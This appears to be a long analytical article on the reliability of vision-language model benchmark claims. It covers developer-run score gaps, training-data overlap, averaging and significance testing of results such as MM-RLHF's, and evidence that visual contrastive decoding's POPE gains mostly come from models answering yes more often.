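On benchmarks where ByteDance and Alibaba each ran Gemini 2.5 Pro themselves, they often got different results. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, ByteDance reports 79.1 and Alibaba 83.8. On MLVU, a test of long videos, ByteDance reports 81.2 and Alibaba 85.6. Different versions of Gemini may explain part of this, but gaps of four or five points are larger than many of the leads in either table. With Alibaba's figures for Gemini, Seed1.5-VL would no longer win on MLVU or on SimpleVQA, a test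 of factual questions about images.

Test conditions also differed within Alibaba's table. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists separate scores for thinking and non-thinking modes, which is fairer than comparing one model's thinking mode with another's non-thinking mode. But for video, Qwen3-VL could use up to 2,048 frames, while Gemini got 512, GPT-5 got 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 got 100. The Qwen team acknowledges that this comparison may not be fully fair and attributes the difference to limited resources and restrictions in the rivals' interfaces. In three tests of fine visual detail, the table marks tool use only for Qwen3-VL. Its V* score is 93.7 with tools and 85.9 in thinking mode without them, so most of its ten-point lead over Gemini disappears if neither model has tools. The team also claims the best results on all three tests, but Gemini's thinking mode scores higher on two in the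 team's table.

Neither company's table has error bars. ByteDance had most models give their most likely answer to each image question, which makes results more consistent when the test is repeated, but the scores still depend partly on which questions happen to be on the test. Roboflow, a computer vision company, did more to account for variation between runs in its own tests of a 2026 Qwen model. Most of its scores are the mean of three runs, and it warns that the gap between two compressed versions is usually smaller than that variation.

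### Overlap with the training data

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL to locate objects using several public collections, including RefCOCO, and then tested it on RefCOCO. The model scored 92.1, against 74.6 for Gemini and 66.8 for GPT-5. Because the test examples resemble the training data, part of the gap may reflect familiarity with RefCOCO's photographs and answer format. Familiarity probably does not explain the whole gap, because the team put a lot of work into locating objects, and Qwen3-VL also leads by a wide margin on some other tests of that skill.

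ByteDance says its internal benchmark should avoid overfitting, among other problems. The company removes duplicated data, periodically replaces tasks and sources, and prefers images that are not on the public web. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on this benchmark with 61.6, ahead of ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL with 59.3, but Seed1.5-VL beats Gemini on 23 of 34 public image benchmarks.

Overfitting to the public tests could produce this reversal, but so could a different mix of tasks. The public table has many tests of locating and counting objects, which are Seed1.5-VL's strengths, while the internal benchmark gives more weight to knowledge, reasoning and code. Seed1.5-VL also leads Gemini by 44.1 to 43.1 in the category of unusual tasks that ByteDance designed to test generalisation, which is some evidence against severe overfitting. Still, when a company publishes a less flattering internal result,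 readers can use it to check the impression they get from counting benchmark wins.

One category in the internal results is close to a second hallucination test. It covers captions, questions that cannot be answered from the image, and prompts that do not match the image. Seed1.5-VL scores 47.7 in this category and Gemini scores 54.9, a larger gap than on HallusionBench.

### One number for hallucination

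HallusionBench has 346 images and 1,129 questions written by experts, according to *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). It targets errors in which a model answers from what is usually true instead of what the image shows, or is misled by a visual illusion. It does not measure how often a model invents objects in a long description.

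ByteDance gives an example of the first kind. Its researchers showed three models a diagram of a neural network layer with one connection in an unusual place and asked for code to redraw it. Seed1.5-VL, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all drew the standard connection instead.

Qwen3-VL's higher score could reflect real progress on this problem. In the last stage of training, the Qwen team used tasks designed to trigger such errors, including counting unexpected numbers of objects and reading difficult clocks. These tasks have a similar purpose to HallusionBench but don't necessarily copy its questions.

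The score also depends heavily on how long a model reasons. GPT-5 scores 65.7 at high effort and 53.7 at minimal effort, a 12-point difference, while Qwen3-VL leads GPT-5 at high effort by only one point. Users who run a model without extended reasoning should therefore not expect the hallucination performance in its headline score. Model size has a smaller effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3-VL scores 65.4 with 8 billion parameters, 67.4 with 32 billion and 66.7 with 235 billion.

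Developers have continued to use this test. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench*, a page that tracks published scores, lists 16 results, the highest being 70.0 for Qwen3.5-27B. The developers reported all 16 themselves, and the site has verified none. Researchers who study hallucination often choose other tests. For example, *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates Qwen3-VL on POPE and MMHal-Bench, neither of which is in Alibaba's release table.

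### Safety in independent rankings

Developers sometimes release a model without a technical report. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it had published neither a report nor a model card, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Readers had to rely partly on outside rankings, such as the model's second place on Vision Arena, where users vote between models' answers. Such rankings avoid some of the problems that arise when a developer tests its rivals' models, but user votes don't test safety.

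Including safety can change a model's ranking. The *Annual Report on Image Understanding Capabilities* from the University of Hong Kong's business school ranks Qwen-VL third on three core abilities, but sixth when safety and responsibility are also counted. GPT-4o and Claude rank highest either way.

In its 2026 test, HKU Business School evaluated 28 models in Chinese and ranked them separately on core visual abilities and safety. Gemini 3 Pro leads on core abilities, while ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models lead on safety, which covers bias, compliance with social values and attempts to manipulate the model through images. Some leading foreign models did poorly on safety. The safety ranking may not hold in other languages or under other countries' norms, but the test does show that a model's rank on visual abilities is a poor guide to its rank on safety.

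## How much a table of many gains proves

A developer can summarise a long results table by averaging the gains or by counting the rows that improved. The MM-RLHF results for LLaVA-OV-7B illustrate both because Zhang and colleagues reported every score before and after training. Outside safety, 33 of the 39 rows improved.

### Choosing an average

Seven of the rows cover conversation:

| Row | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain relative to start |
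|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Wild, overall | 90.7 | 97.9 | 7.2 | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-Wild, complex questions | 95.9 | 100.6 | 4.7 | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-Wild, conversation | 81.2 | 88.1 | 6.9 | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-Wild, detailed description | 91.8 | 104.0 | 12.2 | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 65.7 | 71.1 | 5.4 | 8.2% |
| WildVision, Elo-based score | 50.4 | 58.9 | 8.5 | 16.9% |
| WildVision, win rate | 15.2 | 37.2 | 22.0 | 144.7% |

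Let $b_i$ be the score before training and $a_i$ the score after. A ratio of means and a mean of ratios both look like "the average gain", but they give very different answers:

$$\frac{\sum a_i}{\sum b_i}-1=\frac{557.8}{490.9}-1=13.6\%,\qquad \frac{1}{7}\sum\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i}-1\right)=\frac{204.4\%}{7}=29.2\%.$$

The second figure is higher because it gives more weight to gains from a low starting score. The WildVision win rate alone contributes 20.7 of the 29.2 points. The geometric mean of the seven ratios gives a gain of 23.2%, and the median gain is 8.5%. None of these figures matches the advertised 19.5%. The median describes a typical row best, but the rows overlap. Four come from LLaVA-Wild, and one of those is an overall score for the other three.

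Averaging across domains also mixes different units. MME, a general knowledge test scored out of 2,800, rises by 28 points, and the MMHal-Bench rating, scored out of 6, rises by 0.86. With the sign reversed where lower is better, the unweighted average of all 39 changes is 3.1 "points". MME accounts for almost a quarter of that average, although it improved by 1% of its scale, compared with 14% for MMHal-Bench.

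It makes more sense to average only rows in the same unit. Outside conversation, 28 rows are percentages, with a mean gain of 0.82 points and a median gain of 0.49. Weighting the eight domains equally lowers the mean only slightly, to 0.77, but dropping OCRBench, which rose by 7 points, lowers it to 0.59. The typical improvement outside conversation and safety is therefore between half a point and one point.

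Even in the same unit, gains near the top of a scale are hard to compare with gains near the bottom. The POPE score with random absent objects rises from 89.60 to 90.62, a gain of only 1.1% that closes 10% of the gap to a perfect score. The WildVision win rate rises by 145% and closes 26% of its gap. A developer can also choose whether to report unsafety or safety, which changes the size of the relative gain. Average unsafety falls by 65%, from 40.2% to 13.9%, while the same change raises average safety by 44%, from 59.8% to 86.1%.

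That safety figure is a macro mean, which weights its six rows equally even though they range from 18 to 600 items. One changed answer on the 18-item jailbreak test moves the average by 0.93 points, and one on the 600-item test moves it by 0.03. Weighting by items instead gives a fall from 44.4% to 11.8%. The item-weighted mean is less noisy, but the two in-distribution VLGuard rows carry more than half of its weight. A macro mean suits a claim about many kinds of risk, as long as no row is tiny.

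### Ranks and win rates

Some leaderboards avoid mixed units by using only the order of the models on each test. They rank each model by its win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting therefore applies. With at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only rankings can always rank one model above another when every test does, prevent any single test from deciding the whole ranking, and keep two models in the same order when a third is added.

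Win rates fail the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank models A, B and C, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

| Number of tests | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with ten pairwise wins each. Adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17 for A, which doesn't affect the order), because B beats D on all nine tests and A beats D on only six. The order of A and B on each test stays the same.

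An average of scores is also sensitive to how widely the models' scores are spread on each test. Zhang and Hardt replaced part of the answer key on some tests with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on those tests, and so reduces the tests' weight in the average, without changing the models' expected order. They searched for the noise levels that disturbed the overall ranking most. The more the model rankings differed between tests in a collection, the further the overall ranking could move, with a correlation of 0.96 across the collections. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six text tests, at least one model moved by 86% of the ranking's full length.

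These are worst cases, and a before-and-after comparison is less sensitive to the choice of weights. LLaVA-OV-7B's average gain would become a loss only if the few rows where its score fell, mostly those with high-resolution images, had very heavy weight. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the model improved on average, but the size of the gain depends on the weights.

### Noise from the choice of questions

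A different set of questions would have produced slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose a model answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability $p$. Its score on one question is 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$. The sum over $n$ independent questions has $n$ times that variance, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error of the accuracy, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore

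$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The POPE scores that Zhang and colleagues report are probably $F_1$ scores, because an accuracy on 3,000 questions, rounded to two decimals, must end in 0, 3 or 7, and most of theirs do not. The accuracy formula still gives a good idea of the noise. Take a rise from 90% to 91%, close to their largest POPE gain. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.55 and 0.52 points. If separate samples of questions had produced them, the standard error of the difference would be

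$$\sqrt{0.55^2+0.52^2}=0.76\text{ points}.$$

A one-point gain would be compatible with no improvement, because its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) would run from −0.5 to +2.5 points.

Both models answered the same questions, however, and a paired comparison uses this. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the new model gains $g$ correct answers and loses $l$, then

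$$\text{difference}=\frac{g-l}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{g+l}{n}-\left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2}.$$

A one-point gain means that $g-l=30$, but many pairs of $g$ and $l$ satisfy this. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if training had no real effect.

| Correct answers gained | Correct answers lost | Standard error | p-value |
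|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 0.38 points | 0.009 |
| 165 | 135 | 0.58 points | 0.08 |

The gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 235 answers switched between right and wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many switched, so readers cannot tell whether their POPE gains are more than chance variation.

The questions are not independent either, because Li and colleagues wrote six about each photograph. A dark or cluttered photograph may make several of them hard at once. Suppose $m$ questions about one image each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. Their sum has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, which gives

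$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. For POPE, a correlation of 0.2 would give $1+5\times0.2=2$, so the 3,000 questions would give as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The smaller standard error in the table would grow from 0.38 to 0.54 points, and the corresponding p-value would rise from 0.009 to about 0.06.

The relevant correlation is between changes in score, and it varies a lot from test to test. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured correlations between scores of about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template and 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. The correlation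 on POPE may well be low because half of each image's questions are about absent objects, so a model that starts answering yes more often tends to gain on questions about present objects and lose on the rest.

Miller also gives a formula for test size, which shows that under his example assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point gain takes about 8,700 questions and a half-point gain about 35,000. The median gain among the 28 percentage rows is half a point, so most of these gains would be hard to confirm individually.

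### The 18-item jailbreak test

On the jailbreak test with only 18 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 16.7% (three harmful answers) to zero. The usual formula gives a standard error of 8.8 percentage points for the first score and zero for the second, but 18 safe answers don't prove that the model can never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this failure and recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the usual intervals.) In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. One of the methods they recommend, the Wilson interval, has a simple upper limit when a model has no failures:

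$$\frac{1.96^2}{18+1.96^2}=17.6\%.$$

The trained model's true failure rate on such prompts could therefore be as high as its measured rate before training.

The paired result is also available, because the trained model had no failures at all. Three answers must have become safe and none unsafe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all three going the same way would be

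$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=0.25.$$

A p-value below 0.05 on this test requires at least six changes in the same direction. The original model had only three failures, so the improvement could not have been significant even if the trained model had none.

The main safety gains, however, are too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of prompts. Even if the two rates in each comparison are treated as independent samples, the fall from 60.4% to 10.6% on the 558 VLGuard requests with harmless images is about 20 standard errors, and the fall from 41.2% to 8.3% on the 100-prompt multimodal jailbreak test is nearly six standard errors.

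### Counting the rows that improved

The sign test ignores the size of each gain and asks how surprising the number of wins would be if every row were equally likely to rise or fall. Leaving out the tie, LLaVA-OV-7B has 33 rises and five falls. If the rows were independent, the two-sided p-value would be

$$p=2\times\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{38}{i}}{2^{38}}=2\times\frac{584{,}935}{274{,}877{,}906{,}944}\approx0.000004.$$

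The rows are not independent, however. The three POPE versions use the same photographs and probably nearly the same questions about present objects. In Li and colleagues' original results, the share of present objects that one model recognised was exactly the same on two of the versions and 0.6 points lower on the third. Counting benchmarks instead of rows, 24 rise and three fall, if a benchmark with several rows goes with its overall direction, and the p-value is about 0.00005. Counting domains, eight of nine rise:

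$$p=2\times\frac{9+1}{2^9}=0.039.$$

The evidence still favours a real improvement at every level, but the p-value is about 9,000 times larger for domains (0.039) than for rows. Even the domain results aren't independent, because they all come from one trained model, so a p-value that accounted for this could be higher than 0.039.

Unreported benchmarks could also weaken the result. Adding 14 more rows in which the score fell would raise the row-level p-value above 0.05. Nothing suggests that Zhang and colleagues left out that many, and a developer could rule out such omissions by publishing the list of tests before training.

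A sign test also counts the 0.04-point gain on Video-MME the same as the 22-point gain in WildVision win rate. In an example Miller invented, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but loses by 2.5 points on the third. The third benchmark is larger, and after a paired analysis only its result clearly exceeds the noise, so a reader who counted wins would choose the wrong model.

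A significance test also cannot identify why the scores rose. A small p-value rules out only chance, under the test's assumptions. A change in writing style or in how readily the model answers yes can also produce gains that are not due to chance and would recur on new questions of the same type.

### One training run behind every row

The same training method can produce a better or worse model depending on random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers control these choices with a number called a seed, and repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the results vary. Zhang and colleagues report one trained version of each model and no error bars. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ the standard deviation of the paired differences between questions, then the average gain over $R$ runs on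 the same $n$ questions has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}.$$

Adding questions reduces only the second term. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points on POPE, a one-point gain from a single run would be just two standard errors, even with unlimited questions.

The sign test treats the rows as independent, but a lucky run can lift many of them at once, and even a modest correlation could remove most of the apparent certainty. If the directions of the 38 rows have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of the number of wins is $\frac{38}{4}(1+37r)$. Under independence, 33 wins is 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 19. That would fall to 2.1 standard deviations if $r$ were 0.1, and to 1.6 if $r$ were 0.2.

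The other two models, LLaVA-OV-0.5B and InternVL-1B, provide some replication, because most of their rows improved too. If each model counts as one observation, however, three improvements out of three give a sign-test p-value of 0.25, the same as for the three jailbreak answers. This test is too pessimistic because it ignores how large and consistent the gains were. But Zhang and colleagues also varied the settings between models, dropping one stabilising term for InternVL-1B because the results were better without it.

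Variation between answers takes less compute to measure than variation between training runs. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In his example, a second answer reduces the variance by a third, and further repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. For most of its image tests, ByteDance made the model always give its most likely answer. This makes repeat scores agree but doesn't necessarily make them more precise. In Miller's true/false example, the variance is the same as with one randomly sampled answer.

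Scores also vary with the wording of the question. Li and colleagues tested an early LLaVA model with four wordings of the POPE question, and its $F_1$ ranged from 66.7 to 68.7. Its per-object CHAIR score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 across four wordings of the caption request. By comparison, MM-RLHF training improved LLaVA-OV-7B by only 0.83 on the same measure. Using the same wording before and after training removes much of this variation, but a small gain may still depend on which wording the developer used.

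### Tuning on the test scores

Zhang and colleagues chose from up to 25 combinations of learning rates and stabilising weights. If 25 settings were equally good and their measured scores varied independently, the highest score would on average be 1.97 standard deviations above a typical one. If luck in training and testing gave the 28-row average a standard deviation of 0.2 points, choosing the setting with the highest average would add about 0.4 points by chance, or about half of the observed gain of 0.82.

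The bias could be smaller, because neighbouring settings often produce similar models. It could be close to zero if the developers choose settings on separate questions and run the published tests only once. Zhang and colleagues write that conversation and safety improved substantially without such tuning, so the concern applies mainly to the small gains on other benchmarks.

### Testing many rows at once

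A developer may also want to claim improvement on particular benchmarks. If training had no effect and the developer tested each of 39 independent rows at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{39}=86\%$.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommends the Holm procedure for identifying which improvements are real. The researcher sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$th with $0.05/(N+1-k)$, and accepts results until the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false claim to at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. The paper also mentions a less strict option, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false. The usual version finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/N$,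 and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. It requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

An invented set of five results shows the difference:

| p-value | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

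Four of the five p-values are below 0.05. Two of them remain significant under Holm's method, and three under the false discovery rate method. With 39 rows, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.0013 to pass Holm's method. The more favourable version of the POPE calculation, with a p-value of 0.009, would pass only if at least 34 other rows passed first. The large VLGuard gains would pass easily.

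Dror and colleagues also estimate how many datasets show a real improvement, without identifying which ones. For dependent datasets, they conclude that at least $u$ of $N$ improved if $(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$ is at most 0.05, where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$th smallest p-value, and the same condition holds for every smaller $u$. They reanalysed a comparison of two methods for detecting whether product reviews were positive. Ten of the 12 results had been individually significant, but because the 12 tests shared data, the evidence supported a claim of improvement on only six datasets.

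A proper analysis can also strengthen a claim. In a comparison of two programs that analyse sentence structure, the difference was significant on only two of seven independent datasets, but pooling the p-values supported the claim that there was a real difference on at least five. A table of many small gains can therefore be good evidence of a broad improvement, even if few of the gains are significant on their own. But this pooling method needs independent datasets. When Dror and colleagues simulated 100 correlated tests with no real effects, the method wrongly reported effects 23% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

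### What a report should publish

For each benchmark, a report should at least give the number of questions, the number of separate images or other sources, both scores, and the paired difference with a standard error that accounts for clustering. Miller suggests tables like this. For right-or-wrong questions, the developer should also report how many questions only the new model answered correctly and how many only the old model did, which takes two short columns and allows an exact test. Small benchmarks need Wilson or similar intervals.

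The summary should give the formula for any average and say which rows it includes. It should also list every benchmark the developer ran and say how many settings the developer tried and which data were used to choose among them. If the report claims improvement on individual benchmarks, it should correct for the number of tests.

Training several times with different seeds is the most expensive requirement, but it is the only direct way to measure how much results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues used a fifth of the data to compare versions of their method, which saved computing costs. Repeating those smaller runs with three or more seeds would have given a rough estimate of the variation. To credit gains to the new algorithm and not just the additional training, a developer should include a control in the runs, such as ordinary DPO on the same data.

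Finally, developers should release a file with each model's answer and score on every question, where licences and safety allow it. Qiu, for example, used public task-by-task results from 10 programming systems to predict how concentrating a test on a few software projects would affect the precision of scores for 119 other systems. When the test included at least two projects, the predictions were within 3% of the typical measured effect. A similar file for LLaVA-OV-7B before and after MM-RLHF would let readers replace the assumed numbers of changed POPE answers with the real ones.

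## Hallucination scores that rose for other reasons: contrastive decoding, caption length and label errors

Statistics can show that a hallucination score rose by more than chance, but finding out why takes experiments. Researchers have run the most thorough ones on contrastive decoding, a family of methods that change how a model picks its words without retraining it. Many papers reported better POPE scores with these methods, but later work traced most of the improvement to models answering yes more often and to comparisons with a weak baseline.

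### How visual contrastive decoding works

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each possible next token, it computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). They assumed that hallucinations come largely from habits of language, such as naming a fork after a knife. A model that sees only a badly degraded picture should rely on those habits even more, so subtracting its output from the normal output should leave what the image supports. Each token takes five steps:

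1. The model computes logits $\ell(y\mid v,x)$ for every token $y$ from the original image $v$ and the text so far, $x$.
2. It computes a second set, $\ell(y\mid v',x)$, from a copy of the image covered in random noise.
3. The method combines the two sets, usually with $\alpha=1$:
$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid v,x)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid v',x).$$
4. A plausibility cut-off discards every token whose probability under the original image is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely token. The usual value of $\beta$ is 0.1. Without the cut-off, the subtraction could promote an absurd token just because the noise made it even less likely.
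5. The model samples from the remaining tokens.

The answer to a yes/no question depends only on the margin $m=\ell(\text{yes})-\ell(\text{no})$, which VCD changes to $m+\alpha(m-m')$, where $m'$ is the margin with the noised image. Suppose the margin is −0.5 with the real image (a 38% probability of yes) and −2 with the noised one. With $\alpha=1$, the new margin is +1 and the probability of yes is 73%, so the model now favours yes whether or not the object is in the picture.

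*BTS* (Shin, 2026) quotes the original gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. POPE accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% with randomly chosen absent objects, from 81.9% to 85.4% with frequent ones, and from 79.0% to 80.9% with co-occurring ones.

Leng and colleagues' published results already hinted at a problem. On one of the sets with co-occurring objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1% and its recall from 79.2% to 88.8%, but its precision fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. These figures imply that the model answered yes when asked about 37% of the absent objects, up from 29%.

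### Higher accuracy with more false answers

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns of this table are derived from the accuracy and yes-rate it reported. GQA is one of the other two image collections in the full POPE test.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes for present objects | Yes for absent objects |
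|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, co-occurring | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, co-occurring | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

With $h$ and $f$ again as the shares of yes answers for present and absent objects, adding and subtracting POPE's formulas for accuracy ($A$) and the yes-rate ($Y$) gives

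$$h=A+Y-\tfrac12,\qquad f=Y-A+\tfrac12.$$

For COCO, $f$ is therefore $0.392-0.871+0.5=0.021$ with greedy decoding and $0.464-0.886+0.5=0.078$ with VCD. Out of 1,500 absent objects, the model said yes to about 32 with greedy decoding and 117 with VCD. With VCD, it also recognised about 130 more present objects, which outweighed the 85 extra false answers and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Li and colleagues designed POPE to detect false yes answers, which became almost four times as common while the score improved.

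Recognising more objects is useful, since a model that misses a quarter of them is also inaccurate. But saying yes more often is the opposite of reducing hallucination, and it improves accuracy only if the model said yes too rarely to begin with. LLaVA already said yes to more than half of the GQA questions, so the extra yes answers lowered its accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on GQA and A-OKVQA, the third image collection, with all three kinds of absent object, and VCD scored below greedy decoding in all 12 comparisons.

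Subtracting the output for the noised image pushes the answer towards yes because that output leans towards no. On the COCO questions, the model answered yes only 28.2% of the time when given the noised images alone, with an accuracy of 76.7%. By the same formulas, it said yes for 55% of present objects and 1.5% of absent ones. The noise made the model overlook real objects and invent slightly fewer than it did with the clear images. On GQA, too, the false yes-rate was lower with noise, at 19.8% instead of 23.1%.

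Yin and colleagues give an example from outside POPE. When asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, the model wrongly answered four. As noise increased, its answer fell to three, two and then zero because less of the picture was visible. With VCD, it still answered four. They argue that the model failed to connect the word "uncut" to the picture, and that suppressing language habits doesn't fix this.

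### Sham methods and the sampling baseline

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that push answers towards yes without contrastive decoding. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the COCO questions.

| Absent objects | Greedy | VCD | Added instruction | Close calls changed to yes |
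|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Frequent | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| Co-occurring | 83.6% | 81.9% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

Changing close calls to yes beat VCD on all three sets. Like VCD, it reduced accuracy where the model already answered yes often enough, and on the GQA questions with co-occurring objects it did so from 80.9% to 76.4%. Neither sham method is a sensible way to improve a model, but both serve as controls, like placebos in a drug trial. If a method performs no better than these placebos on POPE, its score there is not evidence that it reduces hallucination.

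The baseline also matters, because many papers compared contrastive decoding with sampling, which sometimes picks the less probable answer to a yes/no question. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives a 91.2% probability to "no", which is correct, and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The plausibility cut-off discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The model then always answers correctly, without any contribution from the contrast with a noised image.

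On the COCO questions with random objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with sampling and the cut-off, 87.8% with sampling and full VCD, and 87.1% with greedy decoding. The cut-off therefore accounts for less than half of VCD's gain under sampling in this case, although Yin and colleagues write that it accounts for nearly all of it. The cut-off removes one of two answers only if its probability is below $\beta/(1+\beta)$, or 9.1%, so the choice is still random when both answers are above that threshold. The rest of the gain came with a rise in the yes-rate from 39.8% to 46.4%, which suggests that the shift towards yes contributed to it. With co-occurring objects, the cut-off alone scored higher than full VCD (81.8% against 81.1%).

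Greedy decoding removes the randomness without extra computation. Using it, Shin measured 88.2%, 86.3% and 83.6% on most of the COCO questions, higher than all three scores Leng and colleagues reported for VCD. The implementations differ, so this comparison is rough, but the choice of baseline can matter as much as the method.

Low baselines still appear in recent work. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* presents a method that adjusts a model's internal states as it writes. The paper reports that the method raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 87.3%, compared with a baseline it describes as greedy decoding. But Yin and colleagues' greedy scores for the 7-billion-parameter version average 85.5%, which would reduce the gain to about two points.

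### A look inside the model

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined how contrastive decoding works inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs twice, once with the normal input and once with a degraded one. At each layer, they used a technique called the logit lens to read the yes/no margin as if the model had stopped there. The difference between the two runs' margins is the push toward yes or no that contrastive decoding adds to the answer.

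They compared VCD with two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image in the second run.

A method that reduces hallucination should push false yes answers towards no and leave correct ones alone. Bendre and colleagues measured how well the push separated the model's 3,453 correct yes answers from its roughly 260 false ones. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random false yes gets a smaller push towards yes than a random correct one, so 0.5 means no separation. Pushes, like the margin, are in log-odds.

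| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average push on false yes answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average push on correct yes answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| POPE accuracy (greedy: 85.5%) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy with the same push on every question | 86.5% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the false yes answers further towards yes. ICD pushed in the right direction on average, but only by 0.17. The typical margin was 3.16, so the push was far too small to change most answers.

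The model's internal state contained the information needed for a selective correction. A simple classifier could detect whether the object was in the picture from the state at layer 8, with an AUC of 0.96, and another could detect whether the model was hallucinating from the state at layer 12, with an AUC of 0.97. VCD's push was close to zero up to layer 12 and peaked at layer 19, and later layers cancelled about four fifths of it. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that a late push could still carry earlier information, so the timing is not decisive. Their better explanation is that the degraded run still contains much of the information about whether the object is present, so subtracting one run from the other largely removes it.

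A null result could also mean that the measurement was too crude. To check this, the team built an artificial push against "yes" answers when the object was probably absent. It reached an AUC of about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective method. The test also detected a selective component of just 0.15 log-odds when it was added to VCD's push, which was 24 times that size on average.

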